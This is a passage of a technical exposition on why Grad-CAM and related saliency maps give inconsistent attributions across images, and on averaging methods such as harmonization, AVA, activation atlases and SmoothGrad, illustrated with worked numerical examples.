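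Adding second derivatives does not solve this. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) treats the positions of a layer as players in a cooperative game and scores each by its Shapley value, its average effect on the output over all orders in which the positions could be added. Under a linear approximation of the head, the Shapley values equal the HiResCAM scores. Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, improves this approximation with a second-derivative term. But if the head's only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, its second derivatives are zero within each linear piece, so the new term is zero when the map explains a logit. In Cai's tests the target also included the logarithm of the softmax probability, which has nonzero second derivatives, but the term still raised a combined quality score on ResNet-18 only from 77.10 to 77.22.

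### Saturation

In the previous example a feature needed support from another feature. A head can also have more evidence than it needs. The output is then saturated, and the gradients fall to zero. Let the output be the sum of two features, capped at 1:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - F_1 - F_2)$$

| $F_1$ | $F_2$ | Output $y$ | Gradient for $F_1$ | Drop in $y$ if $F_1$ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
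| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The drop shrinks from 0.8 in the top row to 0.1 in the bottom row, because at $F_2 = 0.9$ the other feature can nearly reach the cap alone. Most of that change in weight is context dependence. Between the two middle rows, the gradient also falls from 1 to 0, but the drop barely changes. A wheel could lose all its weight in this way if a photograph showed slightly more of the car.

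Both examples show that ReLU switching and saturation can each be a real or a spurious effect, depending on the pair of images. We can tell which only by removing the feature.

### Explaining a probability instead of a logit

The published version of Grad-CAM differentiates the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that some implementations differentiate the softmax probability. They derive

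$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial y^i} = P_c(\delta_{ic} - P_i)$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = P_c \sum_{i' \neq c} P_{i'} \left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial y^{i'}}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right)$$

With global average pooling and a linear head, every derivative inside the brackets is constant across images, but the probabilities in front of them vary. Such an implementation therefore gives a ResNet different channel weights for different images, while the published method gives it the same weights for every image.

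If there are only two classes, the sum has one term and the derivative is $P_1 P_2$ times a fixed difference. The factor $P_1 P_2$ is 0.25 when the network gives both classes equal probability and 0.0099 when it gives one class a probability of 99%. It scales all the weights of an image equally, so the proportions between channels stay the same and the final rescaling removes its effect.

With three or more classes the proportions change too. Suppose a linear head has these weights (leaving out the factor $1/Z$):

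| Channel | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Collar | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Fur and collar have equal weight in the dog logit in every image, but their weights in the dog probability depend on which other class is likely. If an image has a probability of 0.6 for dog, 0.4 for wolf and almost nothing for car, the weight of fur is 0.6 × 0.4 × (2 − 2) = 0 and that of the collar is 0.24 × (2 + 1) = 0.72. If the 0.4 belongs to car instead, the weight of fur rises to 0.24 × (2 + 1) = 0.72 and that of the collar falls to 0.24 × (2 − 0) = 0.48.

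This is also context dependence, but of the probability. In this head, fur helps separate a dog from a car but not from a wolf. The map should show this difference if the user wants to know what made "dog" more likely than the other classes, but not if they want to know what raised the score for "dog".

Cai obtains the same formula for whole maps. Before ReLU, the probability map is $P_c$ times a sum of differences between the target class's map and each other class's map, weighted by the other class's probability. Subtracting the other maps can improve the result. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, Cai's probability map for "tiger cat" left out the boxer, which the logit map had covered. But if the network gives the target class a probability very close to 1, the other probabilities are close to zero and the map vanishes. This happened with a picture that ResNet-18 classified as "axolotl"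 with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. To prevent this, Cai computes the map for the sum of the logit and the log-probability. The log-probability still depends on the image's class probabilities, so the weights for this target also vary from image to image.

Lerma and Lucas give another argument for using the gradients of probabilities instead of logits. Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if $t$ depends on the image. The derivatives of the logits change by the derivative of $t$, but those of the probabilities stay the same. Two trained networks could therefore make identical predictions and have very different logit saliency maps.

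The argument applies even to CAM. Adding the same positive number to one channel's weight for every class changes no prediction, but it gives that channel more weight in every map. The constant weights of a linear head therefore depend partly on how the network happens to represent its predictions. Lerma and Lucas prefer probabilities for most methods, but say Grad-CAM may do better with logits because the gradients of the probabilities vanish when the network is confident.

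They also tried log-probabilities and found the Grad-CAM maps barely distinguishable from those for probabilities. The two should be identical after rescaling, because the derivative of $\log P_c$ is the derivative of $P_c$ divided by $P_c$, which is one positive number for the whole image.

### Earlier layers and noisy gradients

The equivalence with CAM holds only at the layer just before the pooling. If we choose an earlier layer, the remaining convolutional layers and their ReLUs become part of the head. Even a ResNet then has different channel weights for different images.

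The number of units that switch on or off also affects the derivative. At an early layer, the derivative of the logit with respect to an activation is a sum over all the paths between them that run through active units, so each unit that switches adds or removes paths. In a network with many layers, slightly different inputs can therefore have very different derivatives. This effect is known as shattered gradients, and Draelos and Carin attribute the white-noise look of pixel gradients to it. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained networks on clothing pictures, and the ones with added nonlinear functions had the noisiest saliency maps, which fits this explanation.

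Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, measured how much worse Grad-CAM gets at earlier layers using the Pointing Game, which counts how often a map's highest value falls on the object or within 15 pixels of it. With a ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC photographs, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at its best layer. At most earlier layers it scored below 69.6%, the score for always choosing the centre of the image. The Pointing Game measures localization, not agreement with the network, but a map that scores worse than a fixed point is unlikely to be a good explanation either.

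Methods that don't use gradients avoid this noise but can be much slower. Cai reports that Score-CAM, which weights each channel by the class score of a masked image, took over 32 hours to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on a ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes. The weights from such methods can still vary between images, because they measure a channel's effect in one image at a time and that effect can depend on context.

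### One weight vector for the whole image

Averaging the derivatives over all positions makes Grad-CAM consistent within one image, but it can destroy consistency between images because the weights at each position then depend on what is at every other position.

Here is a head for which this is the only problem. It scores each position separately by the same rule and adds up the scores. Let $f_p$ be the activation for fur at position $p$ and $s_p$ the activation for a dog's snout, and let the logit for "cat" be

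$$y = \sum_p 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(f_p - s_p)$$

A cat position has $f = 1$ and $s = 0$, which adds 2 to the logit. The derivatives there are 2 for fur and −2 for snout. A dog position has $f = 1$ and $s = 3$, which adds nothing, and both derivatives are 0. Consider two images with two positions each:

| Image | Average derivative, fur | Average derivative, snout | Grad-CAM score of a cat position | HiResCAM score of a cat position | Drop in $y$ without that cat |
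|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat and dog | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The cat has the same feature vector and the same effect in both images, but Grad-CAM halves its score when a dog replaces the other cat. In this example, the inconsistency comes entirely from the method. HiResCAM, which does not average gradients over positions, scores the cat correctly in both images.

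Rebuffi and colleagues use this averaging to explain why Grad-CAM fails at earlier layers. The feature maps there are often not specific to a class and may respond to both dogs and cats. The derivatives could still separate the animals, because they can differ between the dog's positions and the cat's. Averaging over positions removes that difference, so when the activations do not distinguish the classes, the saliency map does not either.

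Their experiment with combined layers supports the explanation. They merged the maps from several layers of VGG-16 into one, using four weighting schemes. Grad-CAM's Pointing Game score fell from 86.6% with the best single layer to 80.6% with the best combination. The score of gradient times activation, which does not average over positions, rose slightly from 86.4% to 86.9%.

Cai defends averaging by arguing that the gradients may be noisy or vanish while the feature maps reliably preserve the spatial structure of the image, so a single weight per channel retains more of that structure. If the derivatives at different positions are noisy measurements of the same quantity, their average is the better estimate. The average misleads only if the network treats the positions differently.

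### Rescaling each map to its own maximum

The last source of variation is the scaling of each heatmap by its highest score, which happens after the raw scores are calculated. Suppose a wheel has a raw score of 4 in two images. If that is the highest score in the first image, but a headlight scores highest in the second with 8, the wheel appears at 1 in the first heatmap and at 0.5 in the second.

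Rescaling can also hide inconsistency. In the example with the cat and the dog, Grad-CAM gives the cat a raw score of 2 in one image and 1 in the other. The cat's score is the highest in each image, so after rescaling both heatmaps show the cat at full brightness.

To compare maps across images, we can skip this step and display the raw scores on a common scale. That is harder if a method rescales internally. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) build a saliency map called FullGrad from gradients at many layers. FullGrad takes the absolute values of each channel's map, stretches them to run from 0 to 1, and then adds the maps up. A channel that hardly matters in an image can therefore count as much as one that matters a lot, and changing the colour scale afterwards won't undo this.

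### Which differences are real

A difference in attribution is context dependence if the feature's effect on the output differs between the images, and an artefact if it does not. By that standard, the sources fall out as follows:

| Source | Possible with global average pooling, a linear head and logits at the last layer? | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Context inside the feature vectors | Yes | Context dependence, but the vectors are no longer equal |
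| ReLU switching and saturation | No | Context dependence as far as the effect of removal changes too, otherwise artefact |
| Softmax probability | No | Context dependence of the probability, not of the logit |
| Noisy gradients at earlier layers | No | Mostly artefact |
| Averaging over positions | No | Artefact of the method |
| Rescaling | Yes | Artefact of the display |

To find the cause of an inconsistency, we can first compare raw scores, which removes the effect of rescaling, and then use logits, which removes the effect of the softmax. We can then replace Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, which removes the averaging of gradients over positions. If equal feature vectors still get different scores, the cause is in the gradients of the head, and we need to remove the feature from both images to find out whether its effect differs.

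Removing part of an image or a layer may produce values unlike any the network processed in training. Removal is still a more direct test than the gradient, because it measures the change in the output instead of predicting it.

### A limit on what any saliency map can show

One might hope for a better saliency map that avoids all these compromises. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that two plausible demands on such a map conflict. They consider piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks. On each piece the function has the form

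$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ consists of $D$ numbers. A saliency map assigns one score to each of them, so it also consists of $D$ numbers.

The first requirement is weak dependence on the input, which means that within any one linear piece, the map depends only on $w$ and $b$ and not on where in the piece $x$ lies. The plain gradient meets this requirement. The second is completeness, which means that one can calculate the output from the map and the input. A method meets this requirement if its scores always add up to the output.

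The proof compares the number of parameters with the number of scores:

1. On one piece, the function has $D + 1$ parameters, the $D$ entries of $w$ and the bias $b$.
2. By weak dependence, the map is a function of these parameters alone. It turns $D + 1$ numbers into $D$ numbers, so two different sets of parameters must share a map.
3. By completeness, the map and the input determine the output. The two functions must therefore have the same output at every $x$ in the piece.
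4. Two linear functions that agree throughout a region have the same parameters, which contradicts step 2.

For example, $2x$ and $2x + 1$ both have a gradient of 2, so knowing the gradient and that $x = 3$ is not enough to tell whether the output is 6 or 7. Step 2 also requires the map to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise, a map could in principle encode the bias in the decimal places of the other scores, though such a map would be undesirable.

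Many methods explain the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at a baseline $x_0$, such as a black image. The result also applies to this form of completeness, with two exceptions. If the network has no biases, the output is exactly $\nabla f(x) \cdot x$. If $x$ and $x_0$ lie on the same linear piece, the bias cancels in the difference. A linear head always meets the second condition because it has only one piece, so CAM's weights account exactly for the difference between the logits of any two images. For ordinary networks, Srinivas and Fleuret regard both exceptions as corner cases, and they add that batch normalization, a standard layer that shifts and scales activations, contributes implicit biases that are often much larger than the explicit ones.

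A method that chooses completeness can behave oddly within a piece. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's distance from the baseline by its average gradient along the straight line between the two points. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it to a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, with a baseline of (0, 0):

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
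|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$, but the method ranks $x_2$ first at (1.5, 1.5) and $x_1$ first at (4, 4). It is debatable whether this is a fault, because the scores correctly account for how the output built up from zero, and the early part of the path crossed a region where the output was more sensitive to $x_2$.

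Srinivas and Fleuret's way out is to use more than $D$ numbers. Their full gradients give scores to the biases as well as to the inputs:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

In image A of the first ReLU example, the features get scores of 0.8 and 0.9 and the bias gets −1, which add up to the output of 0.7. In image B the unit is off and all three scores are 0. The scores add up exactly to the output in both images, but they still differ between the images. A feature's score can also differ from the effect of removing that feature. For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, full gradients assign the whole output to a bias and nothing to $x$, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Once FullGrad combines the scores into a single heatmap, the impossibility result applies again, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge.

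The result does not rule out cross-sample consistency, which is a different condition from weak dependence. Weak dependence lets a map change whenever the network moves to another linear piece, whereas consistency requires equal feature vectors to get equal scores on every piece. But consistency has a similar conflict with the demand that the scores add up to the logit. If the score of each position is a fixed function $g$ of its feature vector and the scores sum to the logit, then

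$$y = \sum_p g(v_p)$$

for every image. This says that the head scores each position separately by one rule and adds up the results. If a head combines positions in any other way, a consistent map cannot account for its output in full, whether it gets its scores from gradients, from masking or from an average over many images.

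## Averaging over similar feature vectors

Harmonization can make the output of any saliency method consistent. It groups similar feature vectors from many images and replaces each vector's attribution with the group's average. Similar patches of forest, for example, then get the same score in every image, however much their original scores differed.

Stomberg and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2023 to correct the differences in intensity between the satellite tiles' Grad-CAM maps. Their later paper, *Building consistency in explanations* (2025), tests harmonization with more networks and saliency methods.

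### How harmonization works

The 2023 network has a shape that makes similar feature vectors easy to find. Its first part is a U-Net, a type of network whose output has the same height and width as its input. It turns a satellite image with 256 × 256 pixels and ten spectral bands into a grid of the same size with three channels, so every pixel gets a feature vector of three numbers. A small head then turns the grid into one score, which runs from 0 for farmland and built-up areas to 1 for protected land. Harmonization takes five steps:

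1. Run all 19,123 training images through the U-Net and keep the feature vector of every pixel.
2. Apply a saliency method to the head, which gives each feature vector an attribution. For Grad-CAM, leave out the ReLU, because negative scores are evidence for human influence.
3. Divide the space of possible feature vectors into small cubes.
4. For each cube, average the attributions within each image, and then average these image means.
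5. For a new image, compute the feature vectors and look up the average for each vector's cube. This step needs neither the head nor the saliency method.

The procedure averages finished attributions, so it works for methods that use no gradients. Write $I_Q$ for the set of images with at least one feature vector in cube $Q$, and $\bar a_{n,Q}$ for the mean attribution of image $n$'s vectors in that cube. The harmonized attribution is

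$$h(Q) = \frac{1}{|I_Q|}\sum_{n \in I_Q} \bar a_{n,Q}$$

Here is a made-up example with two channels, where the cubes are squares with sides of 0.1:

| Image | Feature vector | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.62, 0.14) | 5 |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.12) | 6 |
| 1 | (0.68, 0.17) | 7 |
| 2 | (0.64, 0.18) | 2 |
| 2 | (−0.42, 0.33) | −3 |
| 3 | (0.61, 0.11) | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.47, 0.36) | −5 |

Five of the vectors have a first number between 0.6 and 0.7 and a second between 0.1 and 0.2, so they share a square. The averages for the three images in that square are 6, 2 and 1, and the harmonized attribution is the average of these, 3. A plain average of the five values would be 4.2, because image 1 would count three times. The other two vectors share another square, where the average is −4. If a new image contains the vectors (0.66, 0.13) and (−0.45, 0.31), their attributions are 3 and −4.

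A vector such as (0.9, −0.8) falls in an empty square and gets no score. Stomberg and colleagues also leave out cubes with less than half the average density and colour the affected pixels grey. The grey areas show where the training data are too sparse for an average.

Harmonized maps have an $R$ of 1 if we measure it with the same cubes, because all vectors in a cube have the same score. This consistency is therefore not evidence that harmonization works.

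### Results on satellite images

In the 2025 paper, Stomberg and colleagues tested harmonization on two land cover datasets with three convolutional architectures and nine saliency methods. The correlation between methods rose by 0.18 on average, which would close 90% of the gap to perfect agreement from a starting value of 0.8, but less than a quarter of it from 0.2. The average over the 36 pairs of methods could also hide pairs that agreed less after harmonization. Agreement can rise even if the maps don't get closer to what the network computes, since averaging can remove the same real differences from two maps.

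The second test compared the maps with segmentations, which give the true land cover at each pixel. The measure was the micro F1 score, which pools the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) of all classes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}$$

Harmonization improved the score by 12%. A score of 0.50 would rise to 0.56 if the 12% is relative and to 0.62 if it means percentage points. Either gain would be useful for mapping land cover with a network trained only on labels for whole images. The gain is weaker as evidence about explanations, for the same reason that localization scores are.

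The gradient methods other than Grad-CAM were very noisy, and harmonization reduced the noise. It also sharpened the maps of occlusion methods, which mask parts of the input.

The 2023 setup suggests how averaging can sharpen a map. Stomberg and colleagues covered squares of 8 × 8 positions, moving 4 positions at a time, so each measurement could mix several kinds of land. Suppose each forest pixel adds 1 to the score and each road pixel subtracts 1. Covering a square that is half forest and half road doesn't change the score, so all its pixels get 0. But most forest pixels, say nine out of ten, lie in squares of pure forest, so the average for forest is 0.9. Roads are narrow, so perhaps only two out of ten road pixels lie in squares of pure road, and the average for road is −0.2. The harmonized map assigns these averages pixel by pixel, so the edge of the road becomes visible.

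The road's score is still much too weak in this example, and more images would not help, because roads usually have something else beside them. Averaging removes errors that differ from image to image but keeps errors that recur. In the 2023 results, occlusion and Grad-CAM gave similar scores to most feature vectors after harmonization, but the neutral zone between positive and negative vectors was in a different place for occlusion. A recurring error like the road's may explain this difference.

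Stomberg and colleagues avoid the mixing with activation space occlusion sensitivity (ASOS). It simultaneously zeroes all positions whose feature vectors lie in one cube, so it covers forest and road together only if their vectors are similar. In a 2026 thesis, Stomberg presents two such feature-specific methods and describes them as harmonized to some degree by design. These methods cannot be fully consistent for every head, because the effect of removing all the forest may depend on what remains.

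Consistent maps can be compared across places and years. The Norwegian municipality of Alvdal lost many trees between 2017 and 2020, and the harmonized maps show human influence spreading over the valley. The maps for both years use the same table of averages, so a pixel's score can change only if its feature vector has changed.

The maps also distinguish between some forests, marking those around a remote power plant in Sweden as protected in character and those in a Finnish forestry region as shaped by people. The Finnish image shows trees planted in rows. The U-Net evidently encodes such patterns in the feature vectors, so this kind of context remains after averaging.

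Mistakes become consistent too. Wetlands almost always get scores typical of protected land, and so do some brownish peat production fields in the same Finnish region.

### Why Grad-CAM was already well aligned

In the 2025 tests, Stomberg and colleagues found that Grad-CAM attributions were well aligned with the feature vectors even before harmonization. A linear head after global average pooling would produce this result automatically, because Grad-CAM then uses the same channel weights for every image. Harmonization would then correct nothing and would make the map slightly worse by giving all vectors in a cube the same score.

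The 2023 network instead has a head with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, with leaky ReLUs (which keep a small slope for negative inputs) after the hidden layers. Grad-CAM was still well aligned with this head. Before any averaging, its positive and negative attributions occupied clearly separate parts of the feature space, while those from occlusion were mixed in the region between.

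One reason is that Grad-CAM uses the same channel weights at every position in an image. If $\alpha_n$ is the list of weights for image $n$, every feature vector $v$ in that image gets the score $\alpha_n \cdot v$, so the attributions of one vector vary only as much as the weights vary between images. Gradient times activation uses a separate derivative at each of the 65,536 pixels, so it can give the same vector different scores even within an image.

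The last step of the network may also matter. A sigmoid function turns the head's final sum $z$ into the score $\hat y$, and

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \hat y\,(1-\hat y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

If Grad-CAM differentiates $\hat y$, all the weights for an image include the factor $\hat y(1-\hat y)$. As in the earlier example with two classes, this factor shrinks as the network becomes more certain, which changes the map's intensity but not the sign of any weight. This would fit both the varying intensity of the tiles and the clean separation of positive from negative vectors observed in 2023. Differentiating $z$ instead would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the sigmoid.

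The same factor would distort the harmonized average. Although each image counts once, an image with a score of 0.5 would have about 25 times as much influence as one with a score of 0.99, if their derivatives of $z$ are similar in size.

Harmonized Grad-CAM also has a simple form. If the cubes are small enough that all vectors in one are nearly equal to $v$, then

$$h(v) = \frac{1}{|I_v|}\sum_{n \in I_v} \alpha_n \cdot v = \Big(\frac{1}{|I_v|}\sum_{n \in I_v} \alpha_n\Big)\cdot v$$

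where $I_v$ is the set of images that contain $v$. So harmonizing Grad-CAM is the same as averaging its channel weights over the images in which the feature occurs. Training-set averaging uses all images, or all images of a class, whether or not they contain the feature.

Averaging does not correct systematic errors in the weights. In the earlier example, the cat's correct score was 2 in both pictures, but Grad-CAM gave it only 1 in the picture with a dog. Harmonization gives it 1.5 in both, so the scores are consistent but neither is correct.

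### How large the groups should be

The size of the cubes determines which feature vectors count as similar. If each cube contains a vector from only one image, harmonization removes almost none of the noise. If one cube contains every vector, every position gets the same score.

A simple model shows what lies between these extremes. Suppose a group has one feature vector from each of $m$ images. Let $e_i$ be the feature's real effect in image $i$, and let its attribution be $a_i = e_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Without averaging, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2$. If we replace every attribution with the group's mean, it becomes

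$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2$$

The term $\tau^2$ is the variance of the real effects within the group, which averaging erases. The other term is the noise that is left. Averaging therefore helps only if $\tau^2 < \sigma^2(1 - 1/m)$, so the real effects have to vary less than the noise does. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 4 and the real effects vary more as groups get larger:

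| Images in group | Variance of real effects | Remaining noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3 | 0.06 | 3.06 |
| 400 | 6 | 0.01 | 6.01 |

With these numbers, groups of 16 are the best of the five sizes, and groups of 400 are worse than no averaging. Noisy methods need larger groups than accurate ones. The relevant group size is the number of images rather than vectors. Under Grad-CAM, a thousand forest pixels in one image share the same channel weights and so repeat the same error, which is a good reason to average within each image first.

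Stomberg and colleagues tried two sizes on their network and chose 8,000 cubes as a compromise between smooth transitions and computing time. With 64 groups, the colours changed more abruptly, but the maps were otherwise similar. This is unsurprising because the training set contains about 1.25 billion feature vectors, an average of roughly 157,000 per cube even with 8,000 cubes. Well-filled cubes therefore have little noise left to remove, and the two settings differ only in how much detail they lose.

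The number of channels also affects the groups. A network with two channels gave maps very similar to those from a network with three. A network with one channel predicted about equally well, but its maps looked abstract and contained stripes. A grid becomes impractical well below the 512 channels of the earlier example, because ten channels would give about ten trillion cubes with sides of 0.1.

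Small groups preserve the effect of context only if the feature vectors reflect that context. In the earlier example, a wheel raises the logit for "car" by 1 in a street and by 0 in a kitchen. If the two wheels have slightly different vectors, a fine grid can separate them, but a coarse one merges them. If the vectors are equal, no grid can separate them, and the score depends on how often each scene occurs in the training set. With 90 streets and 10 kitchens, the wheel gets a score of 0.9 in both scenes. With equal numbers of each, it gets 0.5 for the same network.

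The contexts in the 2023 averages were partly artificial. Stomberg and colleagues pasted a strip from another image over up to half of each training image to give the network intermediate targets to learn from, and computed the attributions on these composites. A patch of wilderness could therefore appear beside farmland from somewhere else. Such combinations make the averages depend less on which landscapes usually occur together, but some may never occur in real scenes.

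### Grouping whole inputs

One can also average over inputs that are similar as a whole. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, do this for tables of data. Their method, Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA), explains a new case by averaging the explanations of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the training data. Closer neighbours get more weight. With $\rho(x,z)$ for the distance between cases $x$ and $z$, and $\phi_i(z)$ for the Shapley value of feature $i$ in case $z$, the score is

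$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{AVA}}(x) = \frac{\sum_z \phi_i(z)/\rho(x,z)}{\sum_z 1/\rho(x,z)}$$

Suppose a patient has neighbours at distances 1 and 3, for whom blood pressure has Shapley values of 4 and 8. The neighbours' weights are 1 and 1/3, so the patient's score for blood pressure is the weighted average, 5. Bhatt and colleagues compare this to a doctor who draws on experience with similar patients.

Their aim was low sensitivity, a form of stability. They measure it as the distance between the explanation of a case and the explanations of nearby cases with the same prediction. AVA lowered it on all three datasets they tested:

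| Dataset | Average, Shapley values | Average, AVA | Maximum, Shapley values | Maximum, AVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The improvement in the maximum for Iris is much smaller than the reported spread of about 0.3. The method also comes close to guaranteeing lower sensitivity, because two nearby cases usually share most of their neighbours. The comparison with ordinary Shapley values covers sensitivity and complexity (how evenly an explanation spreads over the features) but not faithfulness. Bhatt and colleagues prove that AVA scores are the Shapley values of a weighted combination of the neighbours' games, so the scores describe the model's behaviour around the new case rather than at it.

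AVA averages over neighbours that are similar in all features, so a wheel in a street would be averaged with wheels in other streets, whereas harmonization groups by one position's feature vector and ignores the rest of the image. AVA therefore keeps much of the head's context dependence, but it doesn't provide cross-sample consistency, because two patients with the same blood pressure can have different neighbours.

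AVA would also be hard to apply to photographs because a pixel, unlike a column in a table, doesn't represent the same thing in every input. The same pixel may show a dog in one photograph and the sky in another. Harmonization avoids this problem by matching feature vectors wherever they occur.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that the mean of several explanations of one input is no further from the ideal explanation than those explanations are on average. The proof requires all the explanations to have the same ideal. The wheels in the street and the kitchen have different ideal scores, so the result doesn't extend to averages over different images.

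### Attributions in an activation atlas

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) average attributions over similar activations to study a network that classifies tissue samples (*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*). The network is a large pretrained vision transformer with a linear classifier on top, and it represents each small patch of a slide by one vector per layer. An activation atlas is a two-dimensional chart of what a network represents, with similar activations close together. They built most of their atlases from layer 14 of 24.

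To make an atlas, they used t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors in a plane and tries to keep neighbours together. They then divided the plane into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each cell they also generated an image that produces roughly the average activation, so that people can see what the cell represents. A cell's attribution for class $c$ is the mean of gradient times activation over its $n$ patches:

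$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i \cdot \nabla_{f_i}\, y^c$$

Averaging the products of activations and derivatives can give a different result from multiplying their averages. If one patch has an activation of 4 with a derivative of 1 and another has an activation of 2 with a derivative of 0, the mean of the products is 2, but the product of the means is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The two results are the same when all activations in a cell are equal, as in the formula for harmonized Grad-CAM, and can differ more as cells get larger. Gustav and colleagues average the products, which preserves each patch's contribution to the total.

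Four pathologists labelled the generated images, and each grid cell also had a label derived from the attributions. For nine types of colorectal tissue on a 10 × 10 grid, the pathologists agreed moderately with each other (Fleiss' κ = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The attribution labels matched the pathologists' labels about as well as the pathologists' labels matched each other. For eleven cancer types on a 20 × 20 grid, agreement among the pathologists fell to κ = 0.11, and the attribution labels matched theirs less well.

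Cells that merge similar cancers could cause such a decline, but the pathologists also agreed less about real images of these cancers. Gustav and colleagues conclude that the overlap reflects real similarity between the tissues. They treat agreement as a sign that people interpret the images alike, not as validation of the network. They call the generated images exploratory summaries.

Their groups serve a different purpose from those of Stomberg and colleagues. An atlas summarizes a dataset, and nobody uses its cell averages to colour a new image. Doing so would be awkward because standard t-SNE has no rule for placing new vectors on an existing plot, whereas a fixed grid of cubes can place a new image's vectors immediately.

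### Averaging around one image

Some methods average many gradients but still explain each image separately. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of an image. If $M_c(x)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for class $c$, the smoothed map is

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_s), \qquad \eta_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

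Smilkov and colleagues justify averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image by showing that pixel derivatives can change sharply between an image and a copy that people can't distinguish from it. A noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked best, and averaging over more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye, so their results show that the maps look cleaner but not that they are more accurate.

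SmoothGrad and harmonization remove different things. Take the earlier ReLU example, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_1 + F_2 - 1)$, with $F_1 = 0.8$. To keep the calculation simple, add noise to the features instead of the pixels, so that the sum in brackets has a standard deviation of 0.2. The averaged gradient is then the share of noisy copies in which the unit is on. Harmonization, in this case, averages the gradients of the two images in each pair:

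| Pair | $F_2$ | Drop in $y$ if $F_1$ is set to 0 | Gradient for $F_1$ | Average over noisy copies | Average over the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| First | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

In the second pair, both averages remove the artefact but still give the feature a weight of about 0.5, even though its effect there is close to zero. In the first pair, where the difference is real, averaging over noisy copies keeps most of it, but averaging over the pair removes it.

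When inconsistency comes from sharp local changes in the gradient, smoothing around each image can reduce it with less loss of context. Smoothing cannot guarantee consistency across samples, and it does not help when the inconsistency comes from averaging derivatives over positions or from a sigmoid.

*Expected Grad-CAM* looks more like an average over a dataset. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, address saturation by computing gradients at points between the image $x$ and baseline images $x'$, which they draw at random from a reference dataset. Leaving out a smoothing factor, the channel weight is

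$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[\, d^k_{ij}\;\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big|_{x' + t(x - x')} \right]$$

where $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $d^k_{ij}$ is the layer's activation for the difference between the image and the baseline. The other images serve only as starting points for paths that all end at $x$. A different image has different paths and so gets different weights.

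The term $d^k_{ij}$ depends on the image even when the derivative does not. Unlike ordinary Grad-CAM, Expected Grad-CAM can therefore produce different channel weights for different images when the network has a linear head.

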